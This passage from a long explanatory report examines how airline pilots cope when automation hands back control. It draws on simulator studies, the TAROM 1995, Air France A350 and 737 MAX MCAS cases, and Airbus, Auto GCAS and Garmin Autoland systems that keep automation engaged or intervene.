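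An earlier experiment by Casner and colleagues found much the same with other emergencies. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*, they tested 18 pilots on a stall, low-level windshear and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded later and followed procedures less well when the event came as a surprise.

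Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. They had 26 professional pilots fly a simulated light twin-engine aircraft alone through eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike, a shifting cargo and two normal flights. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Their answers came 49 milliseconds later for every extra point on a five-point startle scale, but surprise had no separate effect.

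Going from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would delay a pilot's answers by only about a fifth of a second. The engine failure itself slowed answers by about a quarter of a second compared with a normal take-off, after the researchers had allowed for startle and surprise. The effects of the lightning and of a blank display faded quickly, but when pilots had to struggle to control the aircraft, their answers stayed slow for the full 28 seconds of the test. Flying an aircraft that was difficult to control seems to have occupied the pilots more than the initial shock did.

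The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. Pilots must recognise a stall to recover from it, but they can sort odd numbers from even ones without explaining what the aircraft is doing. Surprise may do most of its harm when pilots are trying to recognise the stall. Both experiments probably understate the effects of startle, since pilots in a simulator know they are not in danger.

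### TAROM 1995: a climb nobody asked for

On the night of 1 March 1995, an Airbus A310 of the Romanian airline TAROM was cruising at 33,000 feet over Quebec, on its way from Chicago to Amsterdam with 94 people on board. The co-pilot was resting, so the captain was flying, navigating and talking to air traffic control. He was looking down at the flight management system's display when he heard a "whooshing" noise that he took for turbulence, and the autopilot disconnected. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A95H0004* gives the recorded sequence:

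| Time after disconnection | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 33,000 ft, 296 knots; the elevator moves nose-up | Captain is looking at the navigation display |
| 5 seconds | Load has reached 1.94 times normal gravity | Captain pushes the nose down |
| 17 seconds | 35,000 ft, nose 22° up | One pilot pulls while the other pushes; the pull is stronger |
| 25 seconds | Nose almost 30° up | |
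| 42 seconds | About 38,500 ft, 155 knots; first of four stall warnings | Captain starts a stall recovery |
| 77 seconds | Descending through 34,000 ft | Crew engage the other autopilot |
| 102 seconds | About 31,600 ft; autopilot disconnects and the aircraft climbs again | |
| 112 seconds | Climb eases | Crew re-engage the autopilot |

The aircraft climbed, and then descended, at more than 12,000 feet per minute. It levelled off at 35,000 feet about three minutes after the disconnection, and nobody was hurt.

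The Board traced the first pitch-up to a badly adjusted link between the autopilot's servo and the elevator. While the autopilot was engaged, the servo held the elevator about 1 degree nose-down, and the automatic trim tilted the horizontal tail nose-up to compensate. The aircraft therefore flew level, and the crew had no sign of a fault. When the autopilot disconnected, the elevator sprang back and nothing opposed the nose-up trim.

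Airbus's maintenance manual had specified an alignment pin that was too short. After a similar pitch-up on an Asian airline's A310 in November 1994, Airbus asked all operators to check the adjustment with a longer pin. TAROM's mechanics did the check in January 1995, their first on an A310, and reported that the adjustment was correct. Either they used the wrong pin or they did not push the right one all the way in.

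Airbus and the Board disagreed about how much the pilots had contributed in the first seconds. The elevator moved about 2.8 degrees. Airbus calculated that the faulty adjustment could explain about half of that, and attributed the rest to a pilot pulling back. The Board pointed out that the captain was busy with the navigation display and the co-pilot was resting, but could not rule out an instinctive pull. The Board concluded that the servo caused the initial pitch-up and that the crew's "ineffective or inappropriate pitch control inputs" led to the stall. The high speed and a centre of gravity further back than normal contributed.

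The captain first responded after five seconds, close to the FAA's allowance, so a slow start does not explain the stall. In the next half-minute, the pilots used much less nose-down control than they had available. They did not touch the trim, and at times they worked against each other. The autothrottle added power as the speed fell, and when the captain pulled the throttles back, it pushed them forward again.

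A harder push would have been dangerous too. On the Asian A310, the pilots pushed the nose down so firmly that people on board were briefly weightless. The aircraft then pulled up at 2.15 times normal gravity, and some passengers were injured. To stabilise an aircraft, pilots need a sense of how much control input to use, and few airline pilots get to develop that sense at cruising speed.

Investigators never established why the autopilot disconnected. A brief false warning of low hydraulic fluid may have caused it. The crew had not recorded the event in the aircraft's log, and mechanics removed the computers that held the fault record before anyone knew the record would matter.

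### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are often badly prepared for this kind of takeover. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators were also shifting from controlling the process to monitoring it. She argued that designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers do not know how to automate. Those parts tend to be the hardest, and they come up when something has already gone wrong.

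An operator who takes over from automation needs more skill than usual but has had less practice, because the automation does the routine work through which people keep their skills. Monitoring does not make up for the lost practice, because people cannot concentrate for long on a system in which almost nothing happens, and the automation may be masking a fault. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training, since its operators rarely have to step in.

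If she is right, pilots who fly by hand less often will fly less well, and monitoring will not keep their minds on the flight. Researchers have tested both predictions in simulators.

### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. All had trained thoroughly in basic instrument flying. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two of them also turned off the flight director. None practised navigating without the flight management system.

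The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach at different levels of automation. Another pilot sat beside them and carried out routine requests but offered no other help. With neither autopilot nor flight director, the pilots kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude most of the time. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. This difference could easily be due to chance. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, though a little rusty.

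Unexpectedly, the pilots flew the missed approach at the wrong speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and autothrottle, but in only 2 of 32 without the flight director. Partial automation can therefore be harder to manage than very little automation. Pilots are often left with partial automation when the autopilot disconnects, because the autothrottle keeps running, as it did on the TAROM flight.

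The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the flight management system, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum height and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no errors. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to work out where they were and what came next.

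The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly switched off the alerts that would have announced them. The third fault made every airspeed display in the cockpit wrong. These are the numbers of pilots out of 16:

| Response | Altimeter lagging | Heading display wrong | All airspeeds wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Compared other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
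| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many followed the faulty instrument anyway. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were wrong, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two stall warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

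About every two minutes during the normal parts of the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, 12 per cent when they followed the flight director by hand and 7 per cent when they flew without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This fits Bainbridge's account of monitoring, but it does not prove that mind-wandering had weakened their skills, because less capable pilots may have been less attentive to begin with.

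Haslbeck and colleagues found a clearer loss of hand-flying precision among pilots at a large European airline. The first experiment, reported in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days and the first officers 16.6. All flew an instrument landing by hand, without the flight director, at the end of a 45-minute session that began in the early hours of the morning.

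The pilots had to keep the aircraft within one dot of the landing beams on the display scale, the limit in a licence test. Seven captains and two first officers failed. If the groups were equally skilled, at least seven of the nine failures would be captains about one time in 20 by chance. Average precision is stronger evidence of a difference between the groups, because the captains' typical deviation from each beam was more than twice the first officers'. But the captains were also 20 years older on average, and they flew an A340, which is far heavier than the first officers' A320. Either difference could have affected the results.

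Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) separated some of these causes by comparing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. These pilots also flew an instrument landing by hand without a flight director. Because each fleet included both ranks, the study could distinguish the effect of recent practice from that of seniority. Fleet was the strongest predictor of precision, with long-haul pilots flying less precisely. Recent practice mattered more than years since flight school or total flight experience.

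### How far the studies conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement about whether pilots keep their hand-flying skills comes from what the researchers measured. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the pointer reached the end of its scale, which on a landing beam is usually two dots. Haslbeck and colleagues set their limit at one dot and also measured smaller deviations. A pilot who drifted one and a half dots off the beam would therefore have exceeded only the limit set by Haslbeck and colleagues.

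Casner and colleagues also made different comparisons, mostly testing the same pilots at several levels of automation. They had no group of pilots who flew by hand every day, so they could show that skills were adequate but not how much better they might have been. Their pilots were volunteers, who may be more confident in their flying, whereas the airline in the other studies assigned pilots to take part.

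Together, the results suggest that well-trained pilots can usually still control an aircraft after long use of an autopilot, but less precisely if they have flown little by hand. Most of the long-haul captains stayed within licence limits. The German experiments did not test whether pilots could diagnose a false instrument, so they neither support nor contradict Casner and colleagues' more worrying result. None of these experiments reproduced a sudden disconnection at high altitude, where the controls are more sensitive and the margin between too slow and too fast is smaller.

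A newer review, Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025), wrongly credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive flying skills fall by about 30 per cent over four months without practice. The four months come from a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe in their introduction. Their figure of about 30 per cent is the share of the variation in navigation performance associated with mind-wandering.

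The error affects how often pilots would need to practise. Leonidov assumes that skill decays exponentially and should stay above 80 per cent of its original level. If pilots lost 30 per cent of their skill in four months, they would reach that threshold after about two and a half months. With a loss of 15 per cent, it would take five and a half months. Nobody has measured the rate for airline pilots well enough to choose between the two.

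### Training for the takeover

Upset recovery training teaches pilots to recognise and correct a stall or an extreme attitude. According to Leonidov, it has been mandatory since 2019, when pilots qualify on an aircraft type and in regular refresher sessions. Pilots may have to fly past the stall warning on purpose to practise a full recovery, and some instructors worry that this could teach them to ignore the warning.

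Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested whether flying past stall warnings in training makes pilots slower to recover later, in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* Half of the 40 airline pilots slowed the simulated aircraft into a stall themselves, flying past each warning. The others started from a paused simulator and recovered as soon as it was running. In a surprise stall afterwards, both groups lowered the nose within about two and a half seconds, so flying past the warnings had not made pilots slower. The pilots who had flown past them also lowered the nose somewhat more gently, although they felt more time pressure. The test came straight after the training and in the same simulator, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

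Surprise is harder to train because pilots usually know what a simulator session will contain. The crew of Air France 447 had all practised unreliable airspeed, but in a predictable exercise. Researchers at Delft University of Technology therefore trained one group of pilots with varied, unexpected problems and another with the same problems in a known order. The news site PsyPost reports that the experiment involved 20 airline pilots, and that those with the unpredictable training used throttle and airspeed better when later surprised. The result is promising, but the experiment was small. Montague, writing for the university, describes the varied training as practice in reframing.

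Some airlines also teach pilots a short routine for calming down and assessing the situation before they act. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed 239 airline pilots who used one such routine, the Reset Method, on real flights. The pilots felt that it reduced stress and left them better prepared. Some had not used it when they needed it because they felt an urge to act quickly, and some found it hard to fit into an upset or an emergency landing. Vlaskamp and colleagues call the difficulty of applying the method when it would help most the "startle paradox", and suggest making the method shorter and simpler.

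In some emergencies, pilots have to make the first control movement before starting a routine that asks them to pause. Forty-two seconds into the TAROM upset, the aircraft was already stalling. But when the autopilot disconnects in level, steady flight, a pilot loses little by holding the pitch and waiting.

More hand-flying on ordinary flights is the most direct remedy for the loss of precision. Leonidov notes that the FAA issued a safety alert in 2017 encouraging airlines to let pilots disconnect the autopilot whenever conditions are suitable, and that Europe's regulator had given similar advice in 2013. But neither regulator requires hand-flying practice more often than the yearly checks, in which the hand-flown part is often brief. How pilots practise also matters. Casner and colleagues judged that following the flight director by hand probably does not keep instrument scanning sharp,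 because the flight director does the scanning and calculation for the pilot.

Hand-flying also only partly prepares pilots for a disconnection in cruise. Aircraft need a working autopilot to use the closely spaced levels above 29,000 feet, so pilots practise mostly lower down, where the aircraft handles differently. Hand-flying does not teach pilots to diagnose faults either, because the instruments on an ordinary flight nearly always agree. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could practise navigation and fault-finding well enough on simple computer-based simulators, which would cost far less than time in a full simulator.

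The FAA's guidance on flight path management combines hand-flying practice with active monitoring of the autopilot, which fits the simulator evidence better than advice on hand-flying alone. Monitoring is the weak point, because Casner and colleagues question whether people can learn to stay focused on a system that rarely fails.

### Does the training work in a real emergency?

There is little direct evidence that any of these remedies helps in a real emergency. The experiments tested pilots in simulators, often within hours of the training, and most simulators cannot reproduce a sustained load like the one on the TAROM flight. The survey of the Reset Method covers real operations, but it records what pilots thought of the method, not whether they flew better.

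Even in the simulator, the benefit of practice is uncertain. Seven of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three instrument faults no better than the other nine. The researchers suggest that airlines may practise a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for new ones. With so few pilots, however, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

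Accident figures cannot easily show whether better training works. Leonidov cites an International Air Transport Association count of 30 loss-of-control accidents between 2012 and 2016, or six a year, which killed 949 people. If better training halved that rate, a single year with three accidents would be weak evidence of the improvement, because a year with three or fewer would happen about 15 per cent of the time at the old rate. Several such years would be stronger evidence, but airlines also replace aircraft, sensors and procedures over that long a period, and any of these changes could explain the improvement.

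## Aircraft that keep the autopilot engaged or recover by themselves

Aircraft designers can make sudden handovers to the pilot rarer. In older designs, the autopilot disconnects completely once its computers lose too much data. Some newer designs remove functions in steps, so the autopilot keeps doing whatever the remaining data can support. A few systems take control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground or the pilot seems unable to fly.

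### Losing functions one step at a time

Without an upgrade, A320-family and A330 aircraft lose the autopilot, flight director and autothrust when fewer than two airspeed sources agree. With the backup-speed upgrade mentioned earlier, which Airbus based on lessons from its A350, all three can stay on with less:

| Air data still available | Original design | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| One air data unit | All three disconnect | All three stay on, but the aircraft cannot land automatically |
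| Only a calculated backup speed | All three disconnect | All three stay on, but only in modes where the pilot selects the target; no automatic landing |
| None | All three disconnect | With flaps and slats retracted, the autopilot holds level flight and a heading |

When only one air data unit is left, the computers check its speed reading against the calculated speed. If that unit fails too, the autopilot can fly on the calculated speed alone. It no longer follows the stored route, but the pilots can select a heading or an altitude. It can still follow the landing beams on an ordinary instrument approach, where pilots usually have to see the runway by the time they are 200 feet above it.

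If the calculated speed fails as well, the autopilot keeps the aircraft level while the autothrust targets the middle of the flight envelope. This mode does not work with the flaps extended, so a pilot must fly the landing, but the crew can first read the checklists, find clear air and decide when to take over. Air France 447 lost all three measured speeds within seconds while its angle-of-attack vanes kept working, so an autopilot with this upgrade should have been able to stay engaged.

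### Estimating airspeed from the wing

The backup speed comes mainly from the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the load factor, which is the lift divided by the weight. In steady, level flight the load factor is 1. In a turn or a pull-up it is higher, because the wing has to produce more lift. A simplified version of the lift equation links these quantities:

n × W = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C

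Here n is the load factor, W the weight, ρ the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient, which measures how much lift the wing produces at a given angle of attack. Well below the stall, C rises almost in a straight line with that angle. Solving for the speed gives:

V = √(2 × n × W ÷ (ρ × S × C))

All the values on the right-hand side of the equation can be found without a pitot probe. Using the standard air density at sea level, 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, gives a result close to the speed a pilot normally sees on the display, so the calculation does not require the altitude either.

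Take an airliner of 64 tonnes, which weighs about 628,000 newtons, with a wing of 122 square metres. Suppose its lift coefficient is 0.1 for every degree above minus 2 degrees. At an angle of attack of 3 degrees in level flight, C is 0.5, and the speed is √(2 × 628,000 ÷ (1.225 × 122 × 0.5)), or about 130 metres per second. That is 252 knots. Errors in the inputs change the estimate as follows:

| Error | Estimated speed | Difference |
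|---|---|---|
| None | 252 knots | 0 |
| Vane reads half a degree too high | 240 knots | −12 knots |
| Weight in the computer is 10 per cent too high | 264 knots | +12 knots |
| Computer ignores a load factor of 1.2 in a turn | 230 knots | −22 knots |

The same vane error affects the airspeed estimate less at low speed, until the wing nears a stall and lift stops rising linearly with angle of attack. At an angle of attack of 8 degrees, the aircraft in this example flies at 178 knots, and a half-degree error changes the estimate by only 4 knots.

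Airbus says the backup speed is accurate to within 15 knots, and the display draws a line through the last digit to remind pilots of this. That is too rough for precise flying, but it would easily expose a false reading of 60 knots in cruise. Pilots can switch back to the measured speed when it recovers, which matters because most ice blockages are temporary. An older Airbus backup showed only coloured bands, and an Airbus representative quoted by FlightGlobal in 2006 summarised its use as "fly the green". Pilots could use that version only below 25,000 feet.

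The calculated speed depends on the angle-of-attack vanes, not the pitot probes. When the vanes froze on the Lufthansa A321 in 2014, a calculated speed could have been wrong even though the measured airspeed was right. Pressure sensors in the engines are another source of backup speed on the A350. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes engines as less sensitive to debris than pitot tubes.

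Boeing's 787 can also calculate a speed from the angle of attack and display it when the measured speeds are unreliable. The 737 MAX lacks this function. In 2019, The Seattle Times reported that Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank had complained internally that managers rejected a similar system for the MAX because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training. A US law of December 2022 requires a different addition to the MAX, a calculated angle of attack that the computers can compare with readings from the two vanes. Public documents give less detail on how long a Boeing autopilot can keep flying with a calculated speed.

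### A pitch limit when other protections are gone

Another Airbus upgrade limits how far a pilot can raise the nose in alternate law, where the usual protection against a stall is missing. One limit applies when the pilot holds the stick back, and the other is the highest pitch the aircraft will keep when the stick is in neutral. Both limits vary with altitude, and the upgrade works only with the flaps and slats retracted.

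The limit slows the loss of speed when a pilot keeps pulling, but it does not directly limit the angle of attack. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch minus the angle of the flight path. If the nose is 5 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft is descending at 15 degrees, air meets the wing at about 20 degrees, which is enough to stall most airliners. Airbus' leaflet for airlines, *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), describes the upgrade as delaying a potential stall. On Air France 447, a delay could have given the crew more time before the continuous stall warning, since the displayed speeds were already recovering.

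Other upgrades add a red "STALL" message to the flight display and a spoken "bank, bank" alert above 45 degrees of bank when the normal protections are unavailable.

### How many aircraft have the upgrades

The leaflet gives the share of each fleet that had the upgrades in February 2026:

| Upgrade | A320 family | A330 | A380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot stays on after more kinds of failure | 52% | 25% | 91% |
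| Calculated backup speed on the display | 31% | 11% | In development |
| Pitch limit in alternate law | 20% | 0% | In development |

Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023), published more than two years earlier, described the backup speed as available on all Airbus aircraft since 2021, which does not match the A380 entry. The first row also covers failures of the flight management system and landing-gear data, so an aircraft counted there may not have every step of the air-data upgrade.

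Airbus provides the software free for compatible aircraft. Installation usually takes less than five hours, and pilots need no extra simulator session. One obstacle is hardware, because only about 70 per cent of A330s have guidance computers that can support the part of the upgrade that deals with flight management failures.

According to Airbus, the autopilot upgrades have reduced autopilot losses after system failures by 70 per cent. The leaflet does not give the number of failures behind this figure, but a large reduction is plausible because the upgrades remove some of the most common reasons for losing the autopilot. Airbus also reports that the backup-speed function activates more than once a day across its fleet.

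Airbus' best-known safety figure, a 90 per cent reduction in loss-of-control accidents, compares the rate of fatal accidents of this kind on fly-by-wire aircraft with the rate on other aircraft, so it does not measure the effect of these upgrades. According to the leaflet, envelope protection helped reduce the rate. Elsewhere, Airbus compares fourth-generation airliners, which have the protections, with third-generation ones. A company page on Airbus flight-envelope protection gives the reduction as 89 per cent and lists the Boeing 777 and 787 among other aircraft with such systems.

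The protections probably account for part of this reduction, because they directly prevent stalls and extreme attitudes. But newer aircraft also have better displays and warnings, and may fly for different airlines on different routes, so the comparison cannot separate these effects. The protections keep working after any single failure but not after every combination of failures, and the upgrades are meant for some of those combinations.

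### The A350 crew that switched off a working autopilot

On 28 May 2023, an Air France A350 with 323 people on board turned back to Osaka after its weather radar failed. As it descended through 30,000 feet, the nose cone that covers the radar, called the radome, collapsed, very likely because of an earlier bird strike. The disturbed airflow disrupted the speed sensors behind it.

The BEA's *Incident to the AIRBUS A350-900 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* (2025) explains how the A350 uses its five speed sources: three air data units, a standby instrument and a calculated backup. The computers compare each source with a reference value and reject any that differs too much. With three or more valid sources, the aircraft stays in normal law. With two, it changes to alternate law but keeps the autopilot and the protections, though the protections may be less effective. With only the backup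 speed, it loses the autopilot and the protections. In that case, the older types with the upgrade may now keep more functions than the A350 did in 2023, since Airbus says their autopilot can fly on the backup speed alone.

The computers never rejected more than three sources at once. They switched the source of the captain's speed display 13 times and changed to alternate law three times, but returned to normal law whenever enough sources recovered. The return to normal law surprised the crew because the manual wrongly described the flight controls' rejection of a source as permanent. The autopilot was available throughout.

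When the flaps extended at 6,000 feet, the displayed speeds fell within seconds, by about 30 knots on one side and 20 on the other. The autopilot and autothrust were using the speed that had dropped by 20 knots, so the engines sped up and the nose came down, although the aircraft had not slowed by that much. The crew switched off the autopilot, autothrust and flight director and flew by hand for the last 20 minutes. They landed safely at 248 tonnes, 41 tonnes above the normal maximum landing weight.

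The BEA concluded that the crew could have flown the approach with the autopilot on, and that this would be the better choice in less favourable conditions because it reduces the pilots' workload. This flight had four experienced pilots in the cockpit, although the captain had only 98 hours on the A350. Their distrust of the automation was understandable, because they saw it respond to a speed they had good reason to doubt and no display showed that the computers were still sorting good sources from bad. They told investigators that such a display would have reassured them.

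### Pulling up for the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to fly into the ground. It uses GPS and a stored terrain map. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it scans the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position and starts a recovery "at the last instant". The pilot may be unconscious after a hard turn, disoriented, or concentrating on a target.

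As an illustration, suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, and the system can pull up at five times normal gravity. One of the five supports the aircraft's weight, and the other four curve its path with a radius of about 250² ÷ (4 × 9.81), or 1,590 metres. The aircraft loses 1,590 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres, before it is level. Each second of delay loses another 125 metres, so the system must leave extra height for the time it takes to roll the wings level and start the pull-up. It can still wait until almost any pilot who intended to pull up would have done so, which keeps needless activations rare.

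The pilot can override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog. On the F-35A, the system first prompts the pilot to act and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond, Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. It returns control once the aircraft is out of danger.

Air Combat Command reports that during development, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. By 2016 it was on more than 600 F-16s and had saved four pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. F-16s still used it in 2026. An Air Force photograph from March of that year, in Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), shows a technician working on its components.

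These counts come from the service that operates the system and leave out any needless activations. The saves are still strong evidence that the system works, because an aircraft seconds from the ground with an unresponsive pilot would almost certainly have crashed without it.

### Landing without a pilot

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways to activate it:

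- A pilot or passenger presses a button.
- The system detects erratic flying, stabilises the aircraft and asks the pilot to respond. If nobody does, it activates.
- A separate emergency descent mode takes the aircraft down, for example after a loss of cabin pressure. If nobody responds after the descent, Autoland activates.

The system broadcasts a distress call, then picks an airport based on weather, wind, runway length and whether it has a control tower. It flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It avoids terrain and significant weather, but cannot detect other aircraft, follow controllers' instructions or check whether a runway is closed. If it loses GPS, it flies straight on until the signal returns. A pilot can cancel it with one press of the autopilot key or the disconnect button. According to AOPA's *Hands off*, a message then explains how to turn it back on, in case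 a passenger pressed the button by mistake.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real flight emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots were conscious, and AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes the operator's account that they put on oxygen masks and that the descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

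According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the pilots chose to leave Garmin's Autoland system on "due to the complexity of the specific situation". Garmin had not designed it for pilots who choose to leave it on. One of the pilots said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The flight manual did not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again.

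The FAA had certified Autoland for emergencies in which pilots cannot fly, which let Garmin meet lower reliability standards than those for airliners' automatic landing systems. Lower standards make sense for that purpose. As an invented example, suppose Autoland would crash on 1 landing in 100, and passengers without a pilot would crash on 90 in 100. Autoland would then prevent 89 crashes in every 100 flights. But if two capable pilots would crash in only 1 emergency in 10,000, using Autoland instead would make a crash 100 times as likely. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has said which requirements they relaxed.

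By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one real activation. Flight tests are still the main reason to trust the system, because one success is weak evidence of reliability. Even a system that failed on one landing in five would probably succeed the first time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: one false reading

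On the 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) took partial control on much weaker evidence, using only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes on any flight. It automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. Boeing added MCAS because the larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted.

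On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left vane that read about 21 degrees too high. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up with the switches on his control wheel, but this only interrupted MCAS, which could start again five seconds after he released the switches. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

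On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to read about 75 degrees soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. The autopilot stayed on for about half a minute and then disconnected. The disconnection allowed MCAS to operate, and five seconds later, with the flaps now up, it moved the tail to push the nose down. The pilots switched off the tail's electric motor, which stopped MCAS, but they could not turn the manual trim wheel at that speed. After they switched the motor back on, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. All 157 people on board died.

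Pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the trim motor. A crew did this when the same aircraft had the same fault the day before the Lion Air accident, and landed safely with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Its safety case relied on pilots diagnosing the fault, yet the NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested their response to unwanted nose-down trim without the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. Those effects, including a continuous stall warning and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, made the real failure much harder to diagnose.

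The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 with revised software. MCAS now compares both vanes and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

### When acting is safer than handing back

An automatic intervention is safer than a handover if the danger is probably real, if a wrong intervention does little harm, and if the pilot could not do better. The systems differ on all of these:

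| System | Evidence before it acts | Result if it acts wrongly | How a pilot stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | GPS position and stored terrain show an imminent collision | A brief, hard pull-up | Override |
| Emergency Autoland | A button press, or no response from the pilot | An unplanned landing | One press of a button |
| Original MCAS | One angle-of-attack reading | Repeated nose-down trim | Switching off the tail's electric motor |

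A hypothetical example shows how much a second sensor matters. Suppose a 737 flown by hand gets close to a stall once in a million flights, and the vane that MCAS uses fails with a high reading once in 100,000. False activations then outnumber real ones ten to one. If both vanes have to agree, and one in a thousand of these failures affects both, a false activation happens only once in 100 million flights, and about one activation in 100 is false.

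Auto GCAS has stronger evidence that a pilot needs help partly because it waits before acting. A fighter diving at a hillside from 10,000 feet may be on an attack run, but one with almost no room left to pull up probably needs help. A function that automatically recovers an airliner near a stall cannot always wait that long, because recovery takes thousands of feet. Its designers have to add independent sensors to confirm the problem, and limit what the function can do in case those sensors are wrong too.

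An airliner that loses its speed readings in level flight needs no urgent manoeuvre. Most of the crews who survived this failure held the pitch, heading and thrust, and an autopilot can do the same without an exact speed reading. It makes little sense to hand the aircraft to a surprised pilot at that moment. The case for keeping the autopilot engaged is weaker if it is following a target that may be false, as the Turkish Airlines autothrottle did near Amsterdam. The Airbus upgrade deals with this by removing the functions that depend most on the missing data.

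### What longer engagement costs

With Airbus' 70 per cent reduction in automatic disconnections after system failures, a pilot who would have experienced one every ten years would experience one about every 33 years. Pilots would get less experience of taking over, but such events were already too rare to keep anyone in practice. Hand-flying on ordinary flights and simulator sessions can replace the lost experience, provided airlines do not cut them because the autopilot is more reliable.

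A more serious drawback is that an autopilot that stays engaged can mask a growing problem. Ice can block the pitot probes and build up on the wings during the same flight. An older autopilot might disconnect because of the blocked probes, giving the pilot a chance to feel the effect of the wing ice while it was still small. An upgraded one could stay engaged and keep compensating until the angle of attack reached its limit. Designers who keep the autopilot engaged for longer therefore have more reason to add an alert for large or long-lasting control commands.

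The remaining handovers are also likely to be harder, because a crew that loses the autopilot despite the upgrades probably has several failures at once and a more complicated aircraft to understand. On the A350, each of the five speed sources can be valid or rejected, which makes 32 combinations. The manual's table of flight-control changes did not include the combination that the Air France crew encountered over Japan.

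Pilots remain just as responsible for a flight when they do less of the flying. The Air Current argues that if the King Air's landing had gone wrong, people would almost certainly have blamed its pilots for using Autoland, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. Reliable Robotics, a US company, is developing an autopilot for the Cessna Caravan that stays engaged from taxi to landing. Because the system is for normal flights, the company cannot use the argument that let Garmin meet lower standards. The company is also working out what a pilot needs to see and control to be accountable for the flight.

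The upgrades look worthwhile for failures in steady flight, because alerts and training can reduce their drawbacks, whereas a surprised crew at high altitude may have less than a minute to respond. But the training has to match how the systems fail. The A350 pilots had practised once, in a demonstration where the speed sources failed one after another and stayed failed. BEA records that in April 2024 Airbus added advice on a collapsed radome to the A350's techniques manual for flight crews. It says crews should judge which speeds are reliable only while the aircraft's path and flap setting are steady.

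## Whether software can recognise unusual situations

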